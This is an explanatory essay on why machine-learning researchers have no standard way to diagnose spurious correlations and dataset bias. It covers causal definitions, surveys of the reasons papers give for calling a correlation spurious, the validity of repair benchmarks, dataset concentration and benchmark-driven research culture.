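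Eisenstein also describes a statistical link as a necessary sign of a spurious correlation in the causal sense. This holds only for cues made of a single feature, not for the paired code words of Feng and colleagues.

### The right test depends on what causes what

Even researchers who accept the causal definition need different tests for different data. Nobody can observe how a review would have read with another sentiment or genre, so Veitch and colleagues look for patterns that an invariant model's predictions must show in ordinary data. Those patterns depend on whether the label causes the text or the reverse.

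Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the suspect property is genre. The reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text. If 80% of the comedies in the data got good ratings and 40% of the horror films did, a model that reads every opinion correctly will predict good ratings at those same rates. It would fail a test that requires the same share of good predicted ratings in both genres. The appropriate test compares the model's predictions across genres separately for films with good ratings and films with bad ones, and the model passes it.

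Suppose a model predicts from the text of a product review whether other shoppers will later vote it helpful, and the suspected bias is that it relies on whether the review is favourable. Suppose also that book buyers write more favourable reviews and vote more readily. A model that judges only the quality of the writing should, on average, give favourable and unfavourable reviews the same score, so the right test is to compare average scores across all reviews. Comparing them separately within each label would mislead. Among reviews voted helpful, the favourable ones are more often about books, where votes are easier to get, and so may be less well written. This model would then appear to treat favourable and unfavourable reviews differently.

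These two patterns match demographic parity and equalised odds, two well-known definitions of fairness that are usually incompatible. ShortKit-ML counts demographic parity as one of its votes whatever the causal structure, which may be one reason why a vote among detectors is hard to interpret. An invariant model must pass the right test, but Veitch and colleagues show that a model can produce the expected pattern without being invariant.

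### Four reasons for objecting to a metal token

Most researchers don't use a formal definition of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers for the reasons they give, or imply, for calling a correlation spurious. Many papers gave more than one reason. In 126 papers (44%) a reason was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 104 (36%) that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it was harmful, and in 53 (18%) that a person would not use it. Only 12 (4%) relied on causation. They found the papers mainly by searching for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", so papers that use only the terms "artifacts" or "Clever Hans" are probably under-represented.

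All four common reasons for concern have been applied to the metal token on chest X-rays, and each seems to call for a different test. If the concern is that the token is irrelevant, one can erase it and see whether the prediction changes. If the concern is new data, one can try the model at another hospital. Comparing the model with radiologists would show whether it works as people do, and comparing error rates across patients would show whether it does harm. The results may differ. If every hospital placed the same token on its sickest patients, a model that relied on it would pass the test at a second hospital but fail the erasure test.

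Bell and Wang add that papers concerned with new data rarely specify which new data. No model can work on every distribution, because for any correlation, some distribution reverses it. Every correlation would therefore count as spurious unless a paper names a target distribution.

### No answer key

Researchers who disagree about definitions could still compare tests by their results if they had datasets with known biases. But they mostly know only the biases they planted themselves, as in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and those for ShortKit-ML. These experiments measure whether a detector finds the kinds of cues its testers thought to plant.

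Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary dataset, so nobody can count how many a detector missed. False alarms are almost as hard to count, because a detector may flag a real shortcut that nobody has confirmed yet. ImageNet dates from 2009, but Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported the watermark shortcut in its carton images in 2023. If a detector had flagged those images in 2015, evaluators might well have counted it as a false alarm.

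Methods for repairing a bias are easier to test, because one can measure accuracy on the worst group, but different benchmarks also rank them differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. *Position* (2026), which argues that research should centre on ideas instead of scores, cites evidence that rankings in machine learning often depend on the choice of test set.

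Bell and colleagues suspected that some of these benchmarks were hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For each one, they trained an ordinary model and a second model that gave extra weight to small groups, then compared how well the two explained the worst group in the test:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{ordinary model})}.$$

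A high $K$ means the shortcut accounts for much of a benchmark's difficulty. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where discouraging the shortcut made results worse. The second test was whether each benchmark ranked methods the same way as other benchmarks with a similar $K$. Waterbirds and CelebA passed, but MultiNLI, the main language benchmark for these methods, did not.

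This is a sensible check, but it measures agreement among benchmarks because there is no ground truth to compare them with. Bell and colleagues made a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it received the same $K$ and the same validity score as the original. That is reassuring about the calculation, but it also suggests that benchmarks built the same way will agree with one another, however little they resemble the biases in a hospital's records. Calculating $K$ also requires labels for the suspect feature, so it can't assess a bias that nobody has identified.

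Bowman and Dahl acknowledged that they knew of no simple test for whether a benchmark validly measures an ability, as Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) note in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The difficulty therefore extends beyond dataset bias to benchmark validity.

### Separate literatures

People who work on dataset bias often don't read the same papers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists seven earlier surveys. Two cover vision, two cover language, one covers medical imaging, and two are general. Each works mainly under one name, such as "shortcut" or "confounder". Only three discuss how to detect the problem, each within a single area. The list comes from researchers who present their own survey as the first complete one, but these facts are easy to check.

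Researchers in different fields also trust different kinds of evidence. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, finds that deep learning is concentrated in computer science while logistic regression is still well established in medicine, and links this to differences in how the fields validate models. A doctor using logistic regression can look for bias by reading the weight on "asthma", a method that isn't available to someone building an image network.

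The separation between fields explains their confused vocabulary better than it explains the lack of a standard. Ideas do cross between fields. For example, the paired pictures in VQA v2 have a close counterpart in edited film reviews, and fairness researchers and shortcut researchers both use worst-group accuracy. Even without sharing ideas, each field could have settled on its own standard, but none has.

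### What researchers get credit for

Finding a flaw in a dataset is slow work that brings little prestige. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States, who worked on problems such as cancer detection, wildlife poaching and loans. It concludes that data is the most undervalued and least glamorous part of AI. The study concerns data quality in general, so it supports an explanation of why few people examine datasets closely, but it provides less evidence about why those who do can't agree on a method.

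Research also concentrates on a small number of datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a field uses $n$ datasets and $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, the coefficient, with a correction for small samples, is

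$$G = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_j x_j}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they use only one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60. A task with ten datasets would have that score if papers used one of them 64 times and the other nine 4 times each. Allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was smaller in language research. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

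Concentrating research on a few datasets may not make diagnosis harder. When hundreds of teams use the same dataset, one good audit serves them all, and researchers know the faults of the most popular datasets best. Koch and colleagues consider some concentration healthy, because a community has to examine a benchmark at length before it can trust the scores. Big datasets are also expensive, and some require medical records or other data that few institutions hold.

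Borrowing datasets from other tasks is more damaging, because the new task may require a model to learn a different feature, and then an audit for the old task doesn't carry over. For example, photographs that are good for telling habitats apart can be badly biased for telling animals apart. In the median computer-vision task, about 72% of the papers that used a dataset used one built for another task, compared with about 27% in the median language task. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that purpose.

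Researchers also claim that narrow tests measure broad abilities, which leaves a diagnosis with nothing definite to check. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world and has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle. Their main examples are ImageNet, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a set of language tests presented as a measure of general understanding. Speech transcription has a clear purpose, so one can ask whether a recording's background hum should affect the transcript. "Visual understanding" is not defined clearly enough to settle the same question about a picture's background. People use a beach to help recognise what is on it, so it is unclear whether a model that does the same has failed. Raji and colleagues object to treating a particular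 collection of pictures as a measure of a general ability, though they don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

### Benchmarks as a way of running a field

Several studies trace these habits to the way the field judges success. In the 1980s DARPA, the American military research agency, promoted shared tasks with fixed data and automatic scoring so that it could see what its grants had achieved. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how researchers began using such benchmarks not only to compare programs but also to justify scientific claims that the benchmarks were never designed to support.

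Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking produced a monoculture in AI research. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the consequence they describe, that slightly improving a proven method is the safest choice when a high-status paper requires a record score.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Position*, report that scores on the leading benchmarks had largely reached their ceilings by mid-2026, and that the usual response was to build new benchmarks without questioning the method of evaluation. They also distinguish the question of whether a machine can behave intelligently from the question of whether it can do so while being safe and open to inspection. The first has answers that don't depend on the evaluator, while people have to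 decide the criteria for the second through deliberation. Whether a model got its answer for an acceptable reason seems to belong with the second question.

Researchers are rewarded for high leaderboard rankings, which a new classifier can earn but a new diagnostic method usually can't, because nobody knows the correct diagnosis for a real dataset. They therefore have little incentive to improve diagnostic methods. However, few of these studies directly test whether the lack of known diagnoses weakens that incentive, and researchers have not ignored the subject. Bell and Wang found 287 relevant papers even with a narrow search.

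The system also has a strong defence, because it worked. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the science of benchmarks, machine-learning researchers broke the statisticians' rule of locking test data away, and benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". ImageNet helped to bring about the deep-learning advances of the 2010s even though its images contained background shortcuts. If the main purpose is to find out which of two designs is better, a bias that affects both equally may do little harm, so researchers had some reason to leave the diagnosis for later. But the same bias can harm patients when a model is used on X-rays from a new hospital.

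### Several methods for several problems

The field may have no standard diagnosis because it has several different problems, and a method that is excellent for one can be useless for another. A partial-input test is a good way to check whether a dataset's labels can be predicted without the intended feature. To find out whether a given model uses a cue, someone has to change the cue. Whether the model will work in a particular hospital is best tested with data from that hospital.

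The disagreement among repair benchmarks supports this view. Bell and colleagues recommend that a developer measure $K$ on the new dataset, find the benchmark with the most similar value and choose the method that did best on it. Bell and Wang likewise want researchers to say which kind of spuriousness concerns them and design tests for it.

The weakness of this position is that developers can choose a test that their model will pass. Verma's fake-news classifiers passed one test on new data and failed another, and a paper could have reported either result alone. Doctors have agreed criteria for when to order a medical test. Allowing different tests for dataset bias would require something similar, with developers committing to a claim and a test of it before seeing the results.

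### Whether more data will dissolve the problem

Another view is that this effort is needed only temporarily, because a model trained on enough varied data will have seen cows on beaches. Good evidence supports part of this view, such as CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar benefit in a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, which averaged 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice the ResNet-50's score.

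The larger network was still underspecified. The standard deviation among 30 copies fell from 2.4 points to 0.8 for pixelated pictures, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 for pictures with altered contrast and from 0.2 to 0.5 for ObjectNet. All 30 shared a pretrained network and differed only in the last stage of training, so copies trained separately from the start might have varied more. This evidence is six years old, but Bersch and colleagues still found a dependence on backgrounds in 2026.

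Making a dataset larger also has a different effect from making it more varied. Lin's example describes the full distribution, so it applies to a dataset of any size, and a billion more examples from the same two sources would not break the tie. Variety can break it by separating features that used to go together, as when Xing and colleagues filmed a third object from both camera positions. But they had to know that camera position shouldn't matter. Unplanned variety may separate some features and leave others together. Liu and He could still distinguish between three of the largest and most general image collections.

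Larger datasets also make some diagnoses harder. Bell and Wang note that the more a dataset grows, the harder it is to know which correlations it contains. Models' prior knowledge grows too, so a benchmark can acquire a shortcut even if its contents stay the same.

### Whether one framework could cover everything

The most ambitious proposals try to unite the field. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* offers one set of definitions for vision, language and medicine, and uses it to classify existing methods for detection and repair. That would help researchers find one another's work. But two teams could accept all the definitions and still reach different diagnoses, because the definitions take the list of relevant features as given, and the teams might disagree about whether grass is relevant to identifying a cow. Shortcut hull learning aims to provide a common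 diagnosis, but it is most convincing for tasks with exactly defined answers.

The theory of Veitch and colleagues comes closer to a general procedure. An analyst names the suspect property, draws a diagram of what causes what, and derives the matching test from it. The same steps apply to photographs, reviews and medical records, and they explain why a test that suits one dataset gives misleading results on another.

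The causal diagram is hard to draw because, as Eisenstein observes, the direction of cause is open to dispute for much text. A film critic may have reached a verdict before writing a review, in which case the label caused the text. If an annotator later read the review and chose the label, the text caused the label. Many datasets fit both descriptions, so two careful analysts could draw the arrow in opposite directions and apply incompatible tests to the same model.
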